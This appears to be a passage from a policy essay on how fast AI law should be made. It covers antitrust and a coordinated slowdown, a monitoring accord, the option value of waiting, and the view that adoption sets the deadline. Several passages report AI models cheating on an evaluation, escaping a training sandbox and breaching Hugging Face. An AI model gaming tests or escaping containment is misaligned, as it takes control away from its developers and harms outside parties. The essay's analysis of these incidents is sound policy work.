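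American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a private deal to improve models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei conceded in September that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Within a week of his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

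The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because similar public statements are not enough by themselves. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has also allowed competitors to campaign together for a law. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies that observed it would be obeying a statute rather than a private agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to the second of Amodei's three steps if companies attempt it privately, and a much smaller one if the government sets the limit.

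### Whether anyone would use the time well

The time gained from a slowdown could also be wasted. Companies might spend it polishing products, and legislators might feel free to put off a decision.

Anthropic's recent delay is a small test of what slowing down can achieve. Amodei says the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh reports that it moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, with over 100 more following. These changes are real, but they mostly reflect a backlog of security work and don't show that a few more months would teach anyone how to control a much stronger model.

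The research needs time, but it is unclear whether it needs one more year or ten. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes a September panel at which the physicist Surya Ganguli said that the science of how groups of models behave was only beginning. That science bears directly on the danger Amodei fears most, because hundreds of agents took part in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

The gain for governments could be small. If a law takes four years and the risk is two years away, a delay of 126 days leaves the law about twenty months late instead of twenty-four. Officials could use the extra four months to hire testers or prepare emergency powers, but not to pass and enforce a major statute at the usual speed.

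### What followed the September call

The main result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
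2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The accord includes something like Amodei's first step but not the limits on progress in his second. It creates no legal requirements, though it says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

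Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for a while that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. This shows that a leading company can pause even if its rivals don't, at least briefly and after an alarming incident. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have since come to believe that their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

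On 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". This delay is a problem for the argument that AI should slow down because government is slow. Congress would have to pass a mandatory speed limit in time, and if it could do that, the case for one would be weaker. A waiting period would still be simpler to write than a full set of safety standards, because legislators would not have to predict which danger will come first. Until they pass one, Anthropic can end its own 14-day wait whenever it wants.

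## The case for waiting before legislating

Fast progress can also be a reason for legislators to hold off. A law written this year will rest on guesses about models that nobody has built, and it may be hard to correct if those guesses are wrong. People who argue for waiting usually accept that technology is outpacing the law.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) that a widening gap between technology and the law is often a reason to wait when a market is new. A government that rushes to close the gap, he says, will be regulating before it knows where the problems are. He reproduces a graph by Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, in which technology moves steadily further ahead of the law, a trend many people see as a reason to hurry.

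Thierer's own position is known as permissionless innovation. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

### Why early definitions go stale

Every law has to define what it covers, which is hard when the subject keeps changing. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in the Lawfare essay *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, give the example of compute thresholds, which apply legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act used such thresholds to single out the largest models. Dickinson and Frazier expected that many more models than legislators intended would soon exceed the thresholds, so rules written for exceptional models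 would apply to ordinary ones.

Advocates of waiting also doubt that computing power is a reliable measure of danger. If better algorithms let a developer build a strong hacking model with less computing power, that model could fall below the regulatory threshold while a larger, harmless one had to follow the rules.

Procedural duties can also become outdated. A Texas bill would have required companies to update their compliance documents whenever they substantially modified an AI system. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Rinehart quotes Dean Ball, who pointed out that frontier models change almost monthly, so companies would be rewriting these documents constantly.

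Dickinson and Frazier argue that a bad statutory definition is hard to fix later, because businesses reorganise around a new law and the people who make a living from compliance come to support keeping it. A large state's mistake can also spread, as when California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) adds that officials have lopsided incentives. The Food and Drug Administration is blamed if it approves a drug that hurts people, but it gets little blame if it delays a drug that would have saved lives, because the people who died can't be identified. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure, and the public would then underestimate the harm its rules cause.

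This is a strong argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weak one against duties such as incident reporting, which make sense however a model works internally.

### Option value

Rinehart borrows his main idea, option value, from finance. Suppose a company can build a factory now or next year, when it will know whether customers want the product. If it builds now and customers don't want the product, it has wasted the money. If it waits, it gives up a year of profit but can still cancel the project. Option value is the benefit of keeping that choice open.

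Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar choice between acting now and keeping the option to act later. A fair assessment of a new rule therefore has to account for the flexibility the government gives up by adopting it.

Economists attach conditions to this reasoning. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, summarises the research. A company should generally demand more than a small expected profit before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff. But a delay counts as an option only if the company has a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make at the end.

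Legislators who wait meet these conditions only partly. Congress keeps its legal power to regulate AI, but deadlock or a more powerful industry could prevent it from using that power. A country that waits to regulate a dangerous technology also has no limit on its losses, unlike the buyer of a financial option, who can lose only the price paid for it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A government is considering a rule that would cost society C = 10. The technology is dangerous with probability p = 0.3, in which case it will cause a loss of L = 50 unless the rule prevents it. If the government waits a year, it will find out whether the technology is dangerous.

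Both choices have a drawback. A rule written now will aim badly and miss a share q of the loss. A rule written next year will aim well, but by then a share f of the loss will be unavoidable. Compared with never regulating, the two choices are worth:

- Acting now: pL(1 − q) − C
- Waiting: p(L(1 − f) − C)

If both drawbacks are zero, acting now is worth 15 − 10 = 5 and waiting is worth 15 − 3 = 12. The difference of 7 is the option value. It comes from the 70% chance that the technology is harmless and a government that waited avoids the whole cost of the rule.

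The drawbacks can shrink or reverse this advantage. Setting the two expressions against each other shows that waiting is better whenever

f − q < (1 − p)C / (pL)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 7/15, or about 0.47. Waiting is better unless the share of the loss that becomes unavoidable is more than 0.47 above the share that a hasty rule would miss.

Faster progress raises f, because more damage can happen in a year. It also raises q, because a rule written today will fit next year's models less well.

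| Scenario | f | q | Acting now is worth | Waiting is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.25 | 10.5 | Wait |
| Fast progress, but the early rule still fits | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Act |
| Fast progress, and the early rule goes stale | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1 | 1.5 | Wait |

People can therefore agree about how fast models are improving and still disagree about whether to legislate, because some worry more about delay and others about poorly targeted laws.

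They may also disagree about the danger itself. Raising the probability of danger from 0.3 to 0.6 would lower the threshold from 0.47 to 0.13. Either raising the possible loss from 50 to 500 or cutting the rule's cost from 10 to 1 would instead lower it from 0.47 to about 0.05. Waiting makes most sense when the rule is expensive and the harm is modest and unlikely. It makes much less sense for a cheap rule against a catastrophe, unless that rule would prevent little more of the loss than a later one.

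The example favors waiting in some ways, because it assumes that a year is enough to settle the question and that the government can then act at once. If passing and enforcing a law takes another four years, f also has to include the damage done during those years.

It also assumes that the government can't undo an early rule. Suppose instead that the government could repeal the rule after learning that the technology was harmless, and recover 8 of the 10 that the rule cost. The threshold would fall from 0.47 to about 0.09, and most of the case for waiting would disappear. The case therefore depends largely on whether Dickinson and Frazier are right that statutes are hard to undo.

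### What waiting leaves in place

A government that waits to pass AI laws can still apply its existing ones. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. He notes that the Justice Department won a case against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and that the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair algorithms. Massachusetts announced that its existing consumer protection law applied to AI.

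Rinehart and Thierer would rather amend old laws that have gaps than start again. In Virginia, Thierer opposed a broad bill on "high-risk" AI and preferred narrower ones. One would have let a state consumer office set up programmes against AI fraud, and another would have required labels on AI-generated content. So waiting, as they mean it, can include a fair amount of small-scale legislation.

Dickinson and Frazier rely more on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot defames someone, a court can ask whether the company culpably released a false and damaging statement, as it would for a newspaper. If an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective or the warnings adequate. Standards such as "reasonable care" aren't tied to a particular technology, so they still apply when the technology changes. Lawsuits also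 uncover facts about how products fail.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), the economist Joshua Gans gives this approach some theoretical support. In his model, making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, because companies that expect to pay consider possible harm when choosing what to develop. But he assumes that the harm is no more likely than not and at most twice as large as the gain from a single step of innovation, so the result has little bearing on catastrophes.

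Liability works badly for very large harms. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can't pay for most of it, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful enough. Victims of a cyberattack may also be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks might justify targeted and temporary statutes to supplement the common law, so their position is closer to that of some supporters of legislation than their rhetoric suggests.

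Existing agencies have a similar limit because they mostly regulate uses of AI, such as lending or advertising. None of the enforcement cases Rinehart cites concerned a model that could hack a network or escape its developer's control. In The Regulatory Review, Nay and Paredes note that many agencies do not focus on technology and that some of their older rules may not fit current systems. Existing law is therefore a good reason to hesitate before writing a new statute on biased advertising, but a weak reason to hesitate before writing one on frontier models.

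Rinehart concedes that keeping the government's option to legislate later leaves companies uncertain about what the rules will be. He thinks this uncertainty partly explains why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps, since one clear law may be cheaper than many state laws and lawsuits.

### When the harm is permanent

Option value was part of environmental economics, where it often favoured caution, long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value, it has an extra reason to preserve it for now.

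Both sides can use this argument. Rinehart sees passing a statute as the step that is hard to reverse, while supporters of early rules see it as letting companies release a dangerous model, especially one that anyone can download. Supporters of early rules have the stronger case where the harm is catastrophic, because no legislature can reverse a mass-casualty attack, whereas Congress did eventually correct its ban on cancer-causing food additives.

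Climate economics offers a way to weigh the two kinds of mistake. One exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting emissions now with waiting for better evidence. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more if they learn slowly and a tipping point could arrive soon. The equivalent question for AI is whether researchers are learning about the dangers faster than the dangers are growing. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason for pessimism much like Collingridge's, which is that firm evidence may come too late.

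### Economic models of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built one of the first economic models of this problem for technologies like generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

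A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output today exceeds the sector's expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to get stuck with the technology, and how much lasting damage would follow. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm.

Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can justify slower adoption. When potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology does more damage if it goes wrong. In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and a 50% chance that any given sector can't switch back. Society should then take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. When the damage is small compared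 with the benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

The direction of the result is more useful than the number of years. The dates are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on the assumed growth and discount rates. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of 500 times the first year's loss. With a 5% discount rate, the second figure would be only about 83.

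In this model, society should wait before using the technology. Private companies adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so the government has to tax its use or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors for a time. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore favor slower adoption, which requires early regulation. Their model offers little support for leaving companies alone while legislators learn.

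Their conclusion depends on society learning about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion can change if people learn only by using the technology. They then learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to schools and the effect on jobs as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That seems right for those examples, but it is less convincing for biological weapons or hacking, where experts can test for the danger before release and a single incident could do extreme harm.

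Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They find that capping a technology's growth in each period, and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. However, the regulator in their model can observe the technology's scale and calculate the right cap, which no government can yet do for language models.

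Waiting to legislate has option value only if legislators learn something in the meantime. A similar condition applies to AI companies that delay in order to work on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts more of its computing into safety research before following its usual path to more capable models. In one scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The scenario's starting figures also come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

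### Keeping the option usable

A government that wants to wait can still prepare. In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock start, like Rinehart, from uncertainty about how AI will develop and how best to govern it. But they stress that governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so officials who wait until they are more certain may have too little time left to prepare. On this view, a government has to spend money and pass some measures now to have a real choice later.

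Rinehart's own argument partly supports funding safety institutes, even if legislation waits. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

Dickinson and Frazier suggest another compromise, a sunrise clause, which delays the start of a law until certain conditions are met. For example, Congress could require audits of frontier models but bring the requirement into force only when an agency has enough experts to judge them. But a hostile administration could block the law indefinitely by never hiring the experts, so a sunrise clause would also need a date by which the law takes effect regardless.

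Advocates of waiting also need to say what they are waiting for. Rinehart wrote in February 2025 that there was value in seeing where problems arise. Since then, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident has exposed some of them. It is now harder to argue that the problems are too vague to legislate about, though critics can still object that the bills in Congress are badly designed.

### How the advocates' positions have moved

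Thierer wanted Congress to act to restrain AI regulators, rather than simply stand back. In April 2025 he proposed a "learning period moratorium" to a House working group to prevent premature regulation. By September, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he was telling a House subcommittee that Congress "needs to act promptly" on a national framework that would promote growth and keep out European-style regulation. But a federal law that stopped states from regulating would remove some of the options that waiting is supposed to preserve.

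Kevin Frazier has become more patient about regulating AI. In an earlier opinion piece, *We need to address the ‘pacing problem’*, he called for action before AI got out of control. By September 2025, he and Dickinson argued that policymakers were far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. In January 2026, Frazier endorsed Amodei's warning that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when technology moves quickly, in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. But he accepted intervention against proven risks at the frontier, and wanted new laws to include expiry dates and funding to collect evidence.

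Ball expects enormous change but has still opposed most regulation. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), he said that some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, but that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". His main fear was that hasty rules would lock society into a bad arrangement.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Ball took seriously the possibility that AI systems doing AI research could lead to superintelligence within months or a couple of years. He listed what American law lacked, including security standards for frontier companies and rules for testing AI built by other AI. He still opposed such standards "at this time", because he doubted that officials could design them well and thought a bad attempt would probably make safety worse.

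But Ball no longer thought the public should simply trust the companies. New laws in California and New York required large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but nobody had the job of checking that they did what they said. He compared this to publishing company accounts without auditors. He expected that within a year or two it would be time for private experts, under federal oversight, to verify the companies' claims. He disclosed a small stake in a start-up that works on AI insurance, a business that could benefit from such checks.

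Ball went further in July 2026, when he signed the Pacing the Frontier statement. But OpenAI had hired him in June to lead a new policy team, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). He wrote his February essay before joining a company that these rules would cover, so it is better evidence that a sceptic of regulation came to want more oversight because AI was advancing quickly.

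## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the deadline

Ball came to want more oversight because models were improving quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that speed is usually a poor guide to how much time governments have. In their view, society changes only as fast as people and organisations do, however fast models improve. A model could double its score on a hard test this year while hospitals, schools and courts carried on much as before, so legislators may have longer to act than the scores suggest.

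*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out this view. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word "normal" allows for enormous change. It describes AI as a tool people can and should keep under control, and rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. It expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, but offers this as a middle estimate, without probabilities.

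### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages of AI progress that move at different speeds and face different limits. First, a new method, such as the large language model, lets AI do more. Companies then build applications, the products that people can use. Adoption comes last, when people and organisations choose those products and rearrange their work around them. Society feels most of the effect only at this last stage.

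Suppose a new model can read chest scans as well as a radiologist. Somebody still has to build it into a product, get a regulator to approve it and connect it to a hospital's records. The hospital has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumour, and the radiologists have to learn when to overrule the model. A better model released halfway through would speed up almost none of this.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They concluded that governments can worry less about how fast capabilities grow and concentrate on how people use AI.

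Governments still have plenty to do, because AI's social effects are harder to predict than its technical progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, made predictions in 2021 that Narayanan and Kapoor call eerily accurate about the technology. He has conceded that his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened in the way they feared by September 2025, and few foresaw that some users would develop delusions while talking to chatbots.

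### What happened to software teams

Software is a hard test for this view, because programmers adopted AI quickly and few regulations slowed them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, wrote far more code, but most of the gain did not reach users.

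| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links: AI writes the code, people still review and release it, and the scarcer input limits the result. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Let C be the code, H the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and Y the finished software:

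Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, while the equal weights are invented for illustration. If C and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Tripling the code without adding human work then raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A better coding model therefore soon stops making much difference, unless AI also takes over some of the reviewing, which Demirer and colleagues think is possible. Their data leave out the software that companies write for internal use.

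Figures from DX, a company that measures the productivity of software teams, support the same conclusion. *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) put the share of code generated by AI at 34% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52% in the second. Yet DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* found that teams' output of pull requests, the proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting, rose only 10% to 15% between November 2024 and February 2026. The output data ends before the second quarter, so the jump in AI-generated code may still show up in output.

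Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich in their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Engineers decide what to build, carry out the plan, and then deliver something they can answer for. AI has shrunk the middle layer but left the outer two largely unchanged. They expect the same pattern in most knowledge work, so they don't expect a sudden wave of layoffs when models cross some threshold of ability.

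The employment evidence they collect mostly fits this argument. Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI contributed. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by such notices, although this count relies on companies answering honestly.

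Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a Harvard Business Review survey that fits the theory less well. Of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to work. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives had fallen for a misleading story. They may be right, but those anticipatory cuts still came before the employers had adopted anything, so job losses can precede adoption if enough managers believe a forecast.

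Slow adoption is also partly a product of law. Narayanan and Kapoor say that liability and industry-specific rules keep people responsible for what AI produces, and they would strengthen those rules. Anyone who cites slow adoption as a reason to leave AI alone is relying on existing regulation, and repealing it would bring the deadline closer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion." If that advice succeeded, it would also bring the deadline closer.

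### Attackers don't have to wait

Retraining staff and satisfying regulators slow the adoption of AI, but they don't slow a criminal with a hacking model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers were abnormal because they can surprise even the developers. He thought this could justify the government in stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never relied on slow adoption to prevent misuse. For misuse, they look at whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and at how well society has prepared.

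Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that changed Amodei's mind about binding law, shows that dangerous capabilities can emerge with little warning. Anthropic says the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The company attributes this to the model's general skill with code. If that is right, other developers who train models to write better code may unintentionally make them better at hacking too.

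Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, which first gave access to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation to repair important software (Anthropic, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company was committing up to $100 million in usage credits. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the limited release a departure from how companies had previously released such models. The programme later added more software makers, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of those partners could affect more than 100 million people. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, which also cover newer models.

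Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview proved AI models were now tools of national strategic importance, and he worried that governments' first responses were at least a year behind. His company benefits from a reputation for building powerful models, but it gave up sales by holding this one back, and the partners could check for themselves whether the flaws were real.

Defenders are the ones slowed by adoption. A model may find a software flaw overnight, but a maintainer then has to confirm the flaw and write and publish a fix, and every user has to install the new version.

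### Resilience instead of limits on models

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their April 2025 essay, they made resilience their general approach to catastrophic risks, along with policies that reduce uncertainty about AI. They have since said it also suits harms that build up gradually.

Their best example is the internet. When worms spread through networks and did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that search for flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.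 The transition was rough, though, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites.

They would treat biological weapons similarly. Instructions from a chatbot are not enough for an attack, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can act at those later steps now, by screening orders for synthetic DNA or tracking who obtains dangerous materials. Such measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. A duty to screen orders would still be a binding rule, so preferring resilience does not justify inaction by legislators.

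They distrust limits on models mainly because they expect the limits to fail. Controls on nuclear weapons have needed a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent scarce ingredient, since the basic techniques are public and rivals can catch up within months. If a government relied on keeping strong models from people who would misuse them, one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the policy.

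The May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary and so harder to justify:

- It restricts something because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers.

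By this measure, Narayanan and Kapoor object to much less than their opponents might think. They rank voluntary testing before release low on the scale, because it could give defenders time to prepare, and they call American controls on chip exports modest. Senator Schiff's licensing bill would have the first two features but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. They worry most about escalation, from checks on releases to restrictions on open-weight models and perhaps on where researchers may work. The American government once treated encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking, as an arms export, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some.

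Resilience also depends on adoption. A small hospital has to find the money, train its staff and install the fixes, and it will do this at the slow pace that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If organisations change slowly, so do society's defences, while an attacker can start the day a model becomes available. Their own premise therefore implies that resilience is urgent, and that governments have less time than the argument about jobs suggested.

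Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. Building resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and someone to run early-warning systems, and they admit that the federal government is not known for competence at such work. They reply that limits gain a few months at most, so governments will need the defences anyway. That seems right, but those months matter most to those who are slowest to make repairs. Project Glasswing used a temporary limit on one model to give defenders a head start. Narayanan and Kapoor call it important but insufficient, because schools, power grids and small government agencies also need help.

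### When the test does the damage

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with their view. When OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July 2026, the company said the two models involved had been trying to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

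The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own testing, so it fits badly with the claim that risks appear when people deploy AI and not when developers build it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that giving an agent a task and the means to act is already a form of deployment. But deployment in that sense can start as soon as a company has something to test, before the slow stages that were supposed to give governments time, such as building products and persuading organisations to buy them.

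Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as an argument for resilience. He praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company distributes open models, so it has an interest in that answer. Better-equipped defenders might well have stopped the intrusion sooner, but only OpenAI could have kept the models inside the test environment.

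### A deadline for each kind of harm

Some harms become serious only after wide adoption, while others can result from just one capable user or one failed system, so governments face a different deadline for each.

| Harm | What has to happen first | When rules need to be in force |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job loss | Many employers reorganise their work around AI | Before most of them have done so, probably some years away |
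| Public services that depend on unreliable AI | Agencies buy it and let older systems and skills go | Before agencies sign the contracts |
| Dependence or delusions among chatbot users | Large numbers of people use chatbots | Already, since more than a billion people use AI |
| A cyberattack or biological attack with a model's help | One capable user gets access | Before release or theft, or before an open model catches up |
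| A model acting outside its developer's control | One company fails to contain it | Before the company starts testing the model |

The law in the earlier example needs four years from first draft to enforcement. If employers will need six years to reorganise around AI, legislators can study the question for two years and still be on time. If a new closed model has a dangerous hacking ability, the British institute's figures suggest that people could download a similar model in four to seven months. A law drafted from the day the closed model was announced would come into force more than three years too late. For a containment failure, the rule has to be in place before the model exists. Only existing government powers or defences already in place can meet the last two deadlines in the table.

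Adoption can be sudden. A national benefits agency could put millions of people on one AI system with a single contract, and if it then dismissed its caseworkers, it would struggle to go back. This is Collingridge's problem again, and legislators worried about it should probably pay more attention to government purchasing than to model release dates. Individuals also adopt much faster than organisations. The number of people using AI passed a billion about four years after ChatGPT's release, so any rules now being written to protect chatbot users are already late.

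Harms that need wide adoption at least show up in data such as hiring figures or layoff notices as they build up, and a government can collect that data cheaply while it decides what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor say one of the most serious gaps in knowledge is whether people are increasingly using AI for high-stakes work without proper supervision.

### Self-improvement as the exception

By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were giving more weight to fast progress than they had a year earlier. In November they and Rishi Bommasani founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest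 critics take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, and so assume that what happens in the laboratory will decide everything. People with the opposite view understand the obstacles well but often want to keep existing institutions as they are.

Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences. They want to remove some of the obstacles, too. Drug trials take years, for instance, so they ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing. In June, Amodei asked drug regulators to prepare for much the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues cite his prediction of a century of progress in a few years as an example of the executives' view.

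Their position has shifted most on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI became capable of it, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* called the framework correct "unless and until" a break such as self-improvement occurs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

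In a note that September, Narayanan responded to a chart of how much of its own work Anthropic had automated. He argued that people were conflating delegating a task to AI with fully automating it, and automating many tasks with automating the whole process. Even an automated process may not produce faster progress, and faster progress does not necessarily compound. He pointed out that AI wrote nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they were releasing software only moderately faster.

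He also doubts that more research output means more discovery. By most measures, science has been slowing down even as individual researchers have become more productive. AI could make the slowdown worse, because researchers who all consult similar models may have similar ideas. He admits it is too early to tell whether this will happen at the AI companies.

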